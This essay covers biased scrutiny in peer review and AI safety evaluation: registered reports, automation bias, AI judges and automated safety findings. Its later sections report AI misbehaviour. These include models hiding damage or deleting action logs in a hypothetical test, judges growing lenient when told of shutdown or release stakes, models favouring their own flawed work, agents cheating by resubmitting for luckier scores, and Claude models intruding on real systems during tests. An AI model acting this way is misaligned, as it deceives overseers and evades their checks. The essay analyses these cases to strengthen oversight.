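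Advance notice is not enough, however. In the 1989 experiment, everyone who expected a conversation knew about it before giving an opinion, yet those who stated their opinions first then had simpler thoughts than people with no audience, apparently because they were collecting reasons why they had been right. Stating an opinion first did not have this effect on people who were answerable to nobody. Many review forms ask for a recommendation before the reasons, which could set off the same defensiveness. It would be easy to ask for the faults first instead.

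Having to explain something is also different from having to defend a judgement. Taber and Lodge's students expected to explain a controversy to others and were still biased. Tetlock and colleagues distinguish passing on information to somebody who knows nothing about a subject from justifying a view to somebody who may know more. In one earlier line of research, passing on information made a common error of judgement worse, while justifying a view reduced it.

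Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when accountability weakens biases, leaves them unchanged or amplifies them. Accountability works best when people learn they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, do not know the audience's views, and expect to be judged on how they reached a conclusion rather than on the conclusion itself. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

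Few workplaces meet these conditions, since employees usually know what their managers want. A company could get closer by having someone outside the project question the reviewer, and by choosing that person only after the reviewer has submitted her report.

### Judging the method or the result

Judging reviewers by their methods has its own problems. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss whether to judge intelligence analysts by how they work or by how often they are right. Rules about method can become a ritual in which analysts put their effort into looking rigorous. Colleagues who check the work may miss errors because they all think alike or because someone senior has intimidated them.

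Judging people by their results can also go wrong. The food company H. J. Heinz once paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying for services before receiving them, at a cost to the company. An analyst could likewise improve her record by making only easy predictions. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a study of forecasters, found that the two kinds of accountability complement each other when events are moderately unpredictable.

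Judging reviewers by results is fair only if the organization can discover both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. A journal may eventually hear that a paper it published was wrong, but it will rarely hear that a paper it rejected was right. If it blames referees only for the errors it discovers, they will learn to reject more papers. Tetlock and Mellers show that analysts who are equally good at telling a real threat from a harmless one can make very different errors, depending on which mistake they think their superiors will punish. This kind of blame changes how readily referees accept papers without making them better at telling good papers from bad.

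### Appointing a devil's advocate

MacCoun includes devil's advocacy among the strategies that deserve wider recognition. A devil's advocate argues against a conclusion because somebody assigned her to, whatever she believes, while a sincere dissenter thinks the conclusion is wrong. An organization can appoint an advocate even when everyone agrees, which is when it most needs one. But her colleagues know she is playing a part, so they may discount what she says. She can also stop once she has raised enough objections to look diligent, whereas a sincere dissenter has a reason to continue until somebody answers her.

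The difference may shrink once the advocate starts work. Little and Nunnari's participants came to favour the side they had to argue for, so an advocate who gets her role before she opens a study may search it for flaws almost as keenly as a real opponent. The same bias will make her a poor judge of whether her objections matter, so someone else should decide. The political scientist Alexander George proposed a more balanced arrangement called "multiple advocacy", also described by Psych Safety, in which a leader hears from advocates of competing options instead of one designated critic.

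Organizations also have to decide which findings get a devil's advocate. The advocate is most useful when a finding pleases everyone reviewing it. An unwelcome finding already has plenty of critics, and adding another makes the scrutiny more uneven.

### Trying the question on a safety test

Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether its model hides its own mistakes. Testers give the model 200 programming tasks in which it is bound to damage some files. A second AI model reads the first model's reports and marks whether each one admits the damage. It marks 198 reports as honest and 2 as dishonest. The reviewer, who hopes to release the model on schedule, writes that the sample is large and the result is clear.

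She then asks herself what she would have checked if the second model had marked 60 reports as dishonest. She would have checked whether the second model had misread the reports, whether the first model had detected that it was being tested, and whether the tasks had put more pressure on it to hide damage than ordinary work would.

Misread reports could explain the good result just as well. She reads 40 of the reports marked honest and finds 5 that leave out some of the damage. If the rest are similar, about 25 of the 198 reports marked honest are dishonest, and the true total is about 27 rather than 2. Her second worry is even stronger here, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. She can drop the third, because unusual pressure to hide damage would make a good result more impressive.

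But the tasks might have put too little pressure on the model. The flipped-result question would not have led her to ask about that, because nobody who sees 60 dishonest reports wonders whether the test was too gentle. She therefore also needs to ask what fault could have produced the result she actually got.

A colleague who wants to delay the release can use the same method on a bad result. If the second model had marked 60 reports as dishonest, he could ask whether he would have trusted it if it had marked only 2, and then read some of the 60 himself.

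Either of them could avoid the work by saying they would have been just as satisfied with the opposite result. They might believe it, since Dunbar's scientists forgot key steps in their own reasoning within two days. The developer should ask for a list of the checks and what each one found, or use results-blind review, so that nobody has to imagine a different result.

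## Hiding the result from the reviewer

The flipped-result question relies on a reviewer imagining a result she hasn't seen and being honest about how she would have treated it. Hiding the real result until she has judged the study makes both unnecessary. If she doesn't know what a study found, she can't check it harder because she dislikes the finding.

Journals have tried two ways of keeping results from reviewers. In results-blind review, the study is finished, but reviewers first see only its question and methods. In a registered report, reviewers judge the study plan before the data exist.

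### The two stages of review

For results-blind review, authors remove the results and discussion from their paper, along with any hint of them elsewhere. Reviewers criticize what is left, and the editor either rejects the paper or accepts it in principle. The same reviewers then read the whole paper. At BMC Psychology, which tried this from 2016 to 2020, they checked whether the results and conclusions strayed unjustifiably from the original question and methods, and the journal could withdraw its acceptance only if they did. Without such a rule, a reviewer who disliked the result could think of new objections to methods she had already approved.

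A registered report moves the first stage of review to before the study. *Practical routes to preregistration* says the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. If reviewers think the plan can answer a worthwhile question, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the authors follow the plan. After that, the authors can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, but they can add unplanned analyses to the final paper. One set of instructions, *Registered Reports Guidelines*, also requires them to upload their raw data and laboratory log.

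Both formats differ from simple preregistration, in which researchers file a dated plan in a registry but no journal reviews it or promises to publish the study.

### Faults that the methods section does not show

| Fault | Finished study, results hidden | Registered report |
|---|---|---|
| A poor control group | Reviewers can spot it, but the study is over | Reviewers can spot it while the authors can still fix it |
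| Authors tried several analyses and kept the one that worked | Reviewers can't tell, unless the authors filed a plan earlier | The approved plan exposes it, if someone compares the plan with the paper |
| A coding mistake that gives an absurd figure | Reviewers can catch it only at the second stage | Reviewers can catch it only at the second stage |
| A coding mistake that gives a plausible figure | Someone has to check the code or data | Someone has to check the code or data |

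Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, discuss a 2010 paper in which the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that high government debt had devastating economic consequences. Politicians cited the paper to justify policy reforms. Other researchers later found that the result depended on a questionable decision to drop some countries and on a major error in an Excel spreadsheet. A reviewer who saw only the methods could have asked how the economists chose their countries but could not have found the spreadsheet error.

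Sometimes the result is a clue that something went wrong. A 2014 study reported that conversations with gay canvassers produced a large, lasting increase in support for gay marriage, which contradicted nearly all earlier research on persuasion. The journal retracted the study after other researchers alleged that the data were invented. Findley and colleagues suggest that reviewers who had not seen the results might have examined the data collection more closely. They might have, but they would not have known the size of the effect, which was the best reason for suspicion.

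Hiding the result therefore removes scrutiny driven by prior beliefs as well as scrutiny driven by desire. A reviewer with well-founded beliefs would do best to start with the studies that contradict them, but she can't identify those studies without seeing the results.

Authors can recover some of this if their plan includes checks on the output. If they state in advance what each control should show and what they will do if it doesn't, they will find it harder to overlook a failed control when they like the main result.

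### Trials of results-blind review

Findley and colleagues edited a special issue of *Comparative Political Studies* that only accepted submissions without results. Some authors sent plans for studies they had not yet done, and others sent papers with the results removed. The editors received 19 submissions, rejected eight without review, and sent ten to reviewers. One author withdrew before review. The journal published three. Reviewers did not seem to mind the format, since 37% of those invited declined, compared with the journal's usual 47%.

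The guest editors thought that reviewers paid more attention than usual to theory, to whether the proposed test fitted it, and to local knowledge of the country. These editors had organized the experiment and presumably hoped it would work, but the journal's permanent editors, who were more sceptical of the format, also thought the reviews were better than average. Nobody put the same papers through ordinary review, so the difference may have come from the choice of papers or reviewers.

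Although reviewers couldn't see the results, they repeatedly asked whether a study would be worth publishing if it found no effect. For many of the rejected papers, and for one of the three accepted ones, they answered no. So a reviewer who prefers positive results can still act on that preference by rejecting studies that might not produce them.

One of the three published studies tested whether images of the United Arab Emirates' rulers increased support for the regime, and found no effect. Its authors told The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, that they were relieved to be guaranteed publication and that the early reviews had improved major parts of the experiment.

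The permanent editors, Ben Ansell and David Samuels, told the blog they were unlikely to repeat the exercise. They pointed out that authors could rewrite a design after seeing their results and then submit it with the results left out. Some reviewers thought it naive to believe the submissions were really results-free. Reviewers also normally ask authors to explain or extend their analyses, and they cannot do this before the decision if they have no results to look at.

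BMC Psychology planned a stronger test, with a small pilot followed by random assignment of papers to results-free or ordinary review. Grant described the plan at its launch in *Reviewing Results-Free Manuscripts*. *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review*, by Button, Clark and colleagues, describes the early stage. For 14 of the first 50 papers, the authors had agreed to take part. Six of those 14 papers had received a first decision, after an average of 46 days instead of the journal's usual 82. But six papers are very few, and reviewers had read only part of each one, so reviewing the rest may have used up some of the time saved. The journal has closed the trial, and no results from a randomized stage seem to have appeared.

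Neither project planted errors, so neither can show whether reviewers find more errors when the results are hidden. Only about a third of Mahoney's referees who saw no results reported the mistake in his paper, which suggests that hiding results can make checking more even-handed without making it thorough.

### Fewer positive results

Research on registered reports has mostly counted how often the authors' predictions came true. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens did this for the first hypothesis in each psychology paper they studied in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). According to O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, they found that the data supported 44% of these hypotheses in registered reports and 96% in ordinary papers. They found the ordinary papers by searching for phrases such as "test the hypothesis" and did not match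 them to the registered reports by journal or topic.

O'Mahony made a closer comparison. She paired each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, and matched their topic and design as closely as she could. On average, the data at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% of those in an ordinary paper.

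Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, found a similar pattern in sport and exercise science. Across all hypotheses, the rates of positive results were 54% in registered reports and 79% in ordinary papers. For first hypotheses alone, they were 70% and 86%, but this difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The sample had only ten registered reports, so one or two unusual papers could have changed these figures a lot.

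Authors choose which studies to register, and this could explain some of the gap. A promise to publish whatever happens is most valuable to someone who expects to find nothing, such as a researcher who doubts a famous result and wants to repeat the experiment. Suppose studies detect a real effect 90% of the time and report a nonexistent one 5% of the time. If a share *h* of the hypotheses are true, then

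share of positive results = 0.9*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*)

About 48% of the hypotheses in registered reports, and about 86% of those in ordinary papers, would have to be true to produce O'Mahony's 46% and 78%. That difference could arise without any bias if researchers registered their riskier ideas. But no choice of hypotheses could produce Scheel and colleagues' 96%, because only 90% of the studies would detect the effect even if every hypothesis were true. Unless ordinary psychology studies are much better at detecting effects than this example assumes, some negative results must have gone missing or turned into positive ones.

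The counts cannot show at what stage negative results were lost. Researchers may have left disappointing studies unsubmitted or tried new analyses until one gave a positive result, and reviewers may have rejected negative results that were submitted. Registered reports discourage all three practices, so their lower share of positive results does not measure how evenly reviewers scrutinized positive and negative results.

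### Higher ratings for quality

In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), Soderberg and colleagues had 353 researchers review the quality of 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. Half of the ordinary papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half covered similar topics in the same journals at about the same time. Each reviewer read one paper of each type, in random order. They rated the question and methods before reading the results, then the analysis and findings, and finally the paper as a whole.

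Registered reports had higher average ratings than ordinary papers on all 19 criteria. They rated substantially higher for overall quality and for the rigour of their methods and analysis. They rated only slightly higher for the novelty of the question, and the data were also compatible with ordinary papers being a little better on that criterion.

Comparing papers by the same lead author helps answer the objection that careful researchers prefer registered reports, but a researcher may still register the project she has planned best. The Center also promotes the format, and its director of research was one of the study's lead authors, so the finding was welcome to some of the people who produced it. The researchers acknowledged that they had not assigned studies to formats at random, and called for a randomized trial. Nosek (2022) set out a plan for one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*.

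The evidence has not become much firmer since. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a summary of a review of the psychology research, describes the evidence as limited but reports potential benefits for quality and the reporting of null results. It adds that these benefits may depend on how well reviewers do their job, and that researchers have hardly studied this.

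A plan also restrains researchers only if someone compares it with what they did. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that Peter Clayson and colleagues examined 92 published brain-wave studies with preregistered plans, some of them registered reports, and found that only 15 had followed their plans completely. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* covers 134 preregistered articles that stated a hypothesis. The original registration contained no hypothesis in 80 cases and a different one in another 13. In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues describe the evidence that preregistration reduces questionable research practices as mixed, and the evidence for registered reports as much clearer.

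### Planning a safety test before anyone knows the result

An AI developer could borrow from both formats, though the evidence for them comes from journals and may not apply to a company deciding whether to release a product. For example, the developer could use them in the earlier test of whether a model hides its own mistakes, in which a second model marks 200 reports as honest or dishonest.

Before running it, the developer writes down which version of the model it will test, which tasks it will use, and what result would delay the release. Suppose it decides to delay if more than 10 of the 200 reports are dishonest. It can choose a strict limit because hidden mistakes would do more harm than a delay, as long as it does so before seeing the result. It then lists the checks it will run on the test itself:

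| Check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| People reread 100 randomly chosen reports without seeing the second model's marks | The second model's count is too low or too high |
| Testers slip in 20 honest and 20 dishonest reports of their own | The second model misses dishonesty, or sees it where there is none |
| Testers look for signs that the first model recognized the test | The model behaved better than it usually would |
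| Testers compare the tasks with ordinary work | The tasks put too much pressure on the model to hide damage, or too little |

The right-hand column guards against a one-sided list of checks. A team that hopes to release the model might plan to look only for false accusations and excessive pressure. Even if it ran those checks after every test, they could only give it reasons to discount bad results. Someone who would rather delay the release should help write the list, and a reviewer from outside the project should approve it.

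The people rereading the reports should finish before anyone tells them the second model's total. Suppose the model marked only 2 reports as dishonest, but they find 12 among their 100. The true total is then probably about 24, and the developer delays the release. If the model marked 60 as dishonest and they find only 2, the true total is probably about 4, and this test gives no reason for delay. The plan can also include a stopping rule, such as reading the other 100 reports whenever their estimate of the total falls between 5 and 15. They will then read more because the answer is uncertain, regardless of whether the estimate is welcome.

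People will still think of new checks after they see the result, and some will be good. Anyone who wants to add a check should first log why she wants it and what finding would change the conclusion, and then log what she found. The Center for Open Science is testing a similar rule for journals in *The Registered Revisions Project*. When reviewers ask for new data or analyses, some authors, chosen at random, submit a plan for the extra work. If the journal approves the plan, it accepts the paper in principle before they do the work. Seven journals took part in a pilot, which had randomized 24 papers by the end of May 2025. Only five had reached a final decision, too few to show whether the rule works.

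A log also lets the reviewer see when someone has repeated a test until it passed. Suppose the first run finds 13 dishonest reports in 200, a second run with reworded tasks finds 12, and a third finds 9. A summary of the third run alone would put the model under the limit of 10. The log includes all three runs, which total 34 dishonest reports in 600, or 5.7%, above the equivalent limit of 5%. If the third version corrected a real fault in the tasks, its result may be the best one to use, but the reviewer can read what the fault was and whether anyone had identified it before the third run.

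### Delays and surprises

Findley and colleagues warn that waiting for reviewers to approve a plan before starting fieldwork, and perhaps trying a second journal after a rejection, could add years to a project. A company could review a plan much faster, but even a short wait matters if engineers are still changing the model, because they may release a different version from the one the plan describes. The researchers who ran the study in the Emirates also felt bound by their approved plan when they thought of useful changes. A developer would need a quick way to approve such changes while the results are still hidden.

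Authors who hide their results from reviewers may also have to hide them from colleagues, who might have noticed something odd. In a company where testers and reviewers share an office, the result may be hard to hide at all.

The most serious drawback is a slow response to something nobody planned for. Suppose the model deletes the record of its own actions during the test. The developer should restrict the model at once and plan the investigation afterwards, because the restriction is easy to lift if the alarm proves false. If the developer must approve a plan before acting, anyone who dislikes the discovery can stall by pointing out that the test was supposed to measure something else. The rules should therefore name someone with no stake in the release who can stop it without waiting for a plan.

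Planned tests are also a poor way to discover new kinds of failure. *Comparative Political Studies* received no qualitative work for its special issue, and Findley and colleagues suspect this is partly because exploratory researchers often cannot state their hypotheses before they start. Testers who probe a model to see what goes wrong often cannot either. Their discoveries still count as evidence. If a model is recorded deleting its log, then the model can do this, whether or not anyone predicted it. But testers who explore freely and find nothing have not shown that the model is safe, and a developer who wants to claim that such deletions are rare needs a test with a fixed number of trials and a limit chosen in advance.

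## People checking the answers of an AI system

People who check an AI system's answer often know that the system is usually right. This gives them a reason to check less carefully, whichever answer they would prefer.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Liu and Gao (2026) explain in *Trusting the Tool* that this bias leads people both to follow bad advice and to miss problems the machine did not flag. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a strict way to measure the first error. Researchers record people's judgements before the machine gives its advice, then count how often wrong advice leads them to abandon a correct judgement.

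*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Some studies of such experts did find the bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check carefully.

### Judging a model that is usually right

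In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 online participants four two-choice questions each. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, so few participants would know the answers. Participants first guessed alone, then discussed the question with an OpenAI model and answered again. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

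Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the conversation. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers without question. Recchia and colleagues report that participants overcame the model's error in 72 cases, and the other figures in this table follow approximately from the overall accuracy:

| | Model's original answer right | Model's original answer wrong |
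|---|---|---|
| Participant's final answer right | 473 | 72 |
| Participant's final answer wrong | 103 | 120 |

Participants avoided 38% of the model's errors but went wrong on 18% of the questions it had got right. Not all of the 72 successes came from good checking. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed it contradicting itself, or worked out the answer from the information it gave.

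Before the conversation, half the participants had also read an AI-written argument for each answer, a version of considering the opposite. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved. The arguments did make people less deferential to the model. On average, the odds people gave its original answer rose about threefold among those who had read both arguments and fivefold among the others. In an unplanned analysis, those who had read both were also more accurate when the model was wrong.

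### Twenty minutes of research

In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 such questions over several weeks. For each one, they gave an initial opinion, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

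The list of suggested questions did not help. Freelancers with it scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts had judged only about 40% of the questions likely to put a non-expert on the right track.

On average, doing research roughly doubled the odds people gave to the correct answer. But it also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when that answer was wrong. This happened even among the last 39 freelancers, who earned an extra $15 for almost every question they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, suggesting that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims.

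Another explanation is that GPT-4 got certain questions wrong because the easily available information about them is misleading. Someone who researched those questions without seeing its answer might have become just as confident in the same mistake. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to see either GPT-4's answer or the opposite answer, and let both groups do the same research.

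Ten more freelancers did the research without an AI answer and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have moved people's scores towards GPT-4's 75%, helping the worst researchers and hindering the best.

### Stronger models

Both models date from 2023, and current ones make fewer mistakes and contradict themselves less, so there is less to gain from checking their answers. If people treated the answers of a model that was right 95% of the time as participants in the first study treated theirs, they would score about 80%. Accepting every answer would score 95%, so it is the better policy for someone who wants a good average, but it catches none of the model's errors.

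Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others questioned a single copy defending one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

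The debate group started almost ten points behind, so some of its gain may reflect an unlucky start. It finished about nine points ahead, but with fewer than a hundred people in each group, a gap of that size could be chance. The single adviser defended the false statement about half the time, so people had much less reason to trust it than the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study had to trust their models.

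### When trust and desire pull together

Automation bias makes reviewers more likely to accept whatever answer a machine gives, while desire-driven scrutiny makes them more likely to accept the answer they want, regardless of where it comes from. For example, a programmer who wants to release her code today might have an AI tool check it for security flaws. If the tool finds none, she is inclined to accept the result both because she trusts the tool and because she wants to finish. If it reports a flaw, she is still inclined to trust the tool, but she also has a motive to question the report. A tester who earns a bonus for each flaw would have both reasons to accept a reported flaw, and a motive to question the tool when it finds none.

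Suppose a neutral reviewer with no special trust in the tool would recheck half of its results. The programmer's trust lowers that rate by 20 percentage points. Her wish to finish lowers it by another 20 points when the result is good and raises it by 20 when the result is bad, so she rechecks 10% of the good results and 50% of the bad ones. This invented example shows how one bias can hide the other. A manager who looked only at the bad results would find that she checks as many as a neutral reviewer would. All the missing checks are on the good results, which nobody complains about.

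An experiment could separate trust in the AI from preference for a particular answer by varying both the verdict and its source, telling some reviewers that the verdict came from a machine and others that it came from a colleague. Recchia and colleagues' participants had no reason to prefer either answer, so those studies measured only trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people could correct suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. People corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. That attitude could reflect either trust in AI or a wish to see it do well.

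Recchia and colleagues warn that two things could affect someone judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth about being aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. The reviewer may expect the model to be right because it usually is, and her employer may prefer a positive answer.

### Whether AI reviewers check unevenly

Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another's work. The checking model's training may have given it habits that resemble preferences, and its instructions can assign it a role, even though it has no career to protect.

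Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would repeat Mahoney's experiment by giving AI referees the same flawed paper with opposite results and counting the flaws they report. *Style over Substance?* (2026) instead reworded papers and found that AI reviewers responded strongly to how confident the writing sounded, while *Prestige over merit* (2025) changed only the author's identity. AI reviewers can also be too generous in general, which is a different problem from uneven checking. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

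In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave language models experimental results for and against biological hypotheses. On average, the models became more confident after supporting results and less confident after contrary ones, as they should, though they tended to overreact. But the models had no stake in the hypotheses, and they were asked to estimate probabilities, not to find faults.

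Liu and Gao came closer to measuring checking. They asked AI models to decide whether pieces of code had security flaws, and supplied notes that appeared to come from a code-analysis program. Some notes contained a false claim, either that flawed code had the safety check it was missing or that repaired code still lacked the check. The models could refute either claim by reading the code.

A model called deepseek-chat recognized 75% of the flawed pieces with true notes, but only 64% with false assurances. It correctly cleared 67% of the repaired pieces with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because the alarm led it to look for the safety check and find it. Liu and Gao then predicted that seven other models would show the same imbalance. On average, false assurances moved those models' verdicts towards the false claim by 16 percentage points more than false alarms did.

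The models also disputed false alarms much more often than false assurances. People are similarly ready to stop checking after good news, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the models wanted the code to be safe. An alarm may simply give a model something specific to look for.

Instructions did not reliably correct the problem. Telling deepseek-chat to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the improvement did not recur on new code. Having the model check each note separately before judging the code worked better, raising accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false. A second model gained only half as much, and that gain could have been due to chance.

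### Giving an AI reviewer a stake

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three AI models judge whether 1,520 fixed answers were safe. The researchers sometimes told the judges, in one added sentence, that low scores would get the judged model retrained, that low scores would get it permanently shut down, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users.

The largest effect was on borderline answers from one set of test questions. One judge marked 33.1% of these unsafe without an added sentence and 23.3% when the sentence said that high scores would lead to release. All three judges were more lenient on these answers whichever sentence was added, by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points. On borderline answers from a second set, the judges were more lenient in five of the nine comparisons, less lenient in three and unchanged in one.

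Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of release to make judges stricter, since an unsafe model could harm many people. They suggest that any mention of high stakes makes the judges avoid conflict. But a judge that favoured the model it was judging would also be lenient in all three cases, to spare that model retraining or shutdown or to get it released. A keyword search of one judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so reading a judge's reasoning may not reveal this kind of bias.

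A model reviewing its own work is in a position closer to an author's. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared how ten models rated the same action when a user presented it and when it appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own. The models often rated their own actions as safer or more correct. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction when the code appeared as their own. Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect.

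The inflated ratings went mostly to bad work. When models rated code in a fresh conversation, a correct solution outscored an incorrect one 99% of the time. When they wrote and rated code in the same reply, the figure fell to 89%. A developer can avoid much of the problem by starting a new conversation for the review.

### Assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges and instructed some of them to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Debate often pushed these judges further towards the belief they had been given. Among Claude Sonnet 4 judges, accuracy rose from 91% to 93% for those with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% for those with a false one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief improved from 4% to 20%. A model that keeps a false belief may only be following its instructions, so these results do not show how it would treat evidence without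 such instructions.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) recorded how assigned beliefs affect an analysis as it unfolds. They gave AI agents opposing views on four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them to analyse the same data rigorously. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one to report.

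In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results then diverged, and the agents widened the gap by choosing what to report. Two agents studying immigration found almost the same small negative effect. The agent with anti-immigration views treated it as evidence, while the agent with pro-immigration views suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and planned further adjustments. That suspicion was reasonable, but the anti-immigration agent had just as much reason to raise it.

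Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a smaller effect of belief alone. In almost 5,000 analyses, telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, while telling them to look for support made a much larger one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among agents given the strongest such instruction than among agents told the hypothesis was implausible. Miao and colleagues' agents may have shown a larger effect of belief because they had a hundred models to choose from.

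Models without an assigned role may not behave like motivated people. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four political experiments on ten models and found that the models' answers did not follow the human pattern. But several models declined to answer too often for a fair comparison, and the experiments concerned opinions on policy rather than the search for errors.

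A reviewer who reads only the final report will usually miss this kind of bias. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of Miao and colleagues' reports, and panels of human experts, deciding by majority, passed 78% of a smaller sample. The pass rates were similar for both sides of each question. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI auditor the full record of each analysis, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 57% of the analyses by agents most strongly instructed to find support, compared with 23% of those by agents with neutral instructions. The conclusions of the analyses it approved still depended on what the agents had been told.

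## Automated safety findings and who wants which answer

AI agents now produce safety evidence as well as review it. They write and run the tests, read the results and draft the conclusions. An automated safety finding is a conclusion about a model's safety that comes mainly from this work.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) gives an example. During some tests of hacking ability, the company's Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. To find such cases, Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. It used agents because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It announced three incidents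 in July, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

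Finding the four known cases is a useful check on the scan, but four is a small number. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a scan that catches them might miss an incident of a different kind.

### Agents that repair other models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the whole research project of training small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering users' mistaken beliefs, leaking personal information and hiding uncertainty.

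Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each one proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

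and combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scored zero instead of 27%, so an agent could not succeed by improving only the easiest test.

Some of the safeguards resemble a registered report. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method without results, and it could not change the paper later. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and approved or rejected the method before anyone knew its score. One benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from the agents.

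After each run, another monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, whatever their scores. It confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A patient who repeats a medical test until she likes the answer follows the same stopping rule. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported.

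The monitor could count only the cheating it recognized, and the agents were not trying hard to hide it. Claude Opus 4.8 also proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating. Using separate copies for these jobs should reduce the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated their own work, but copies of one model may still overlook the same mistake.

On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

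Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' entry was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. The hidden benchmark gives better evidence that the methods work, but not that people would have lost a fairer contest.

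In an early trial on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

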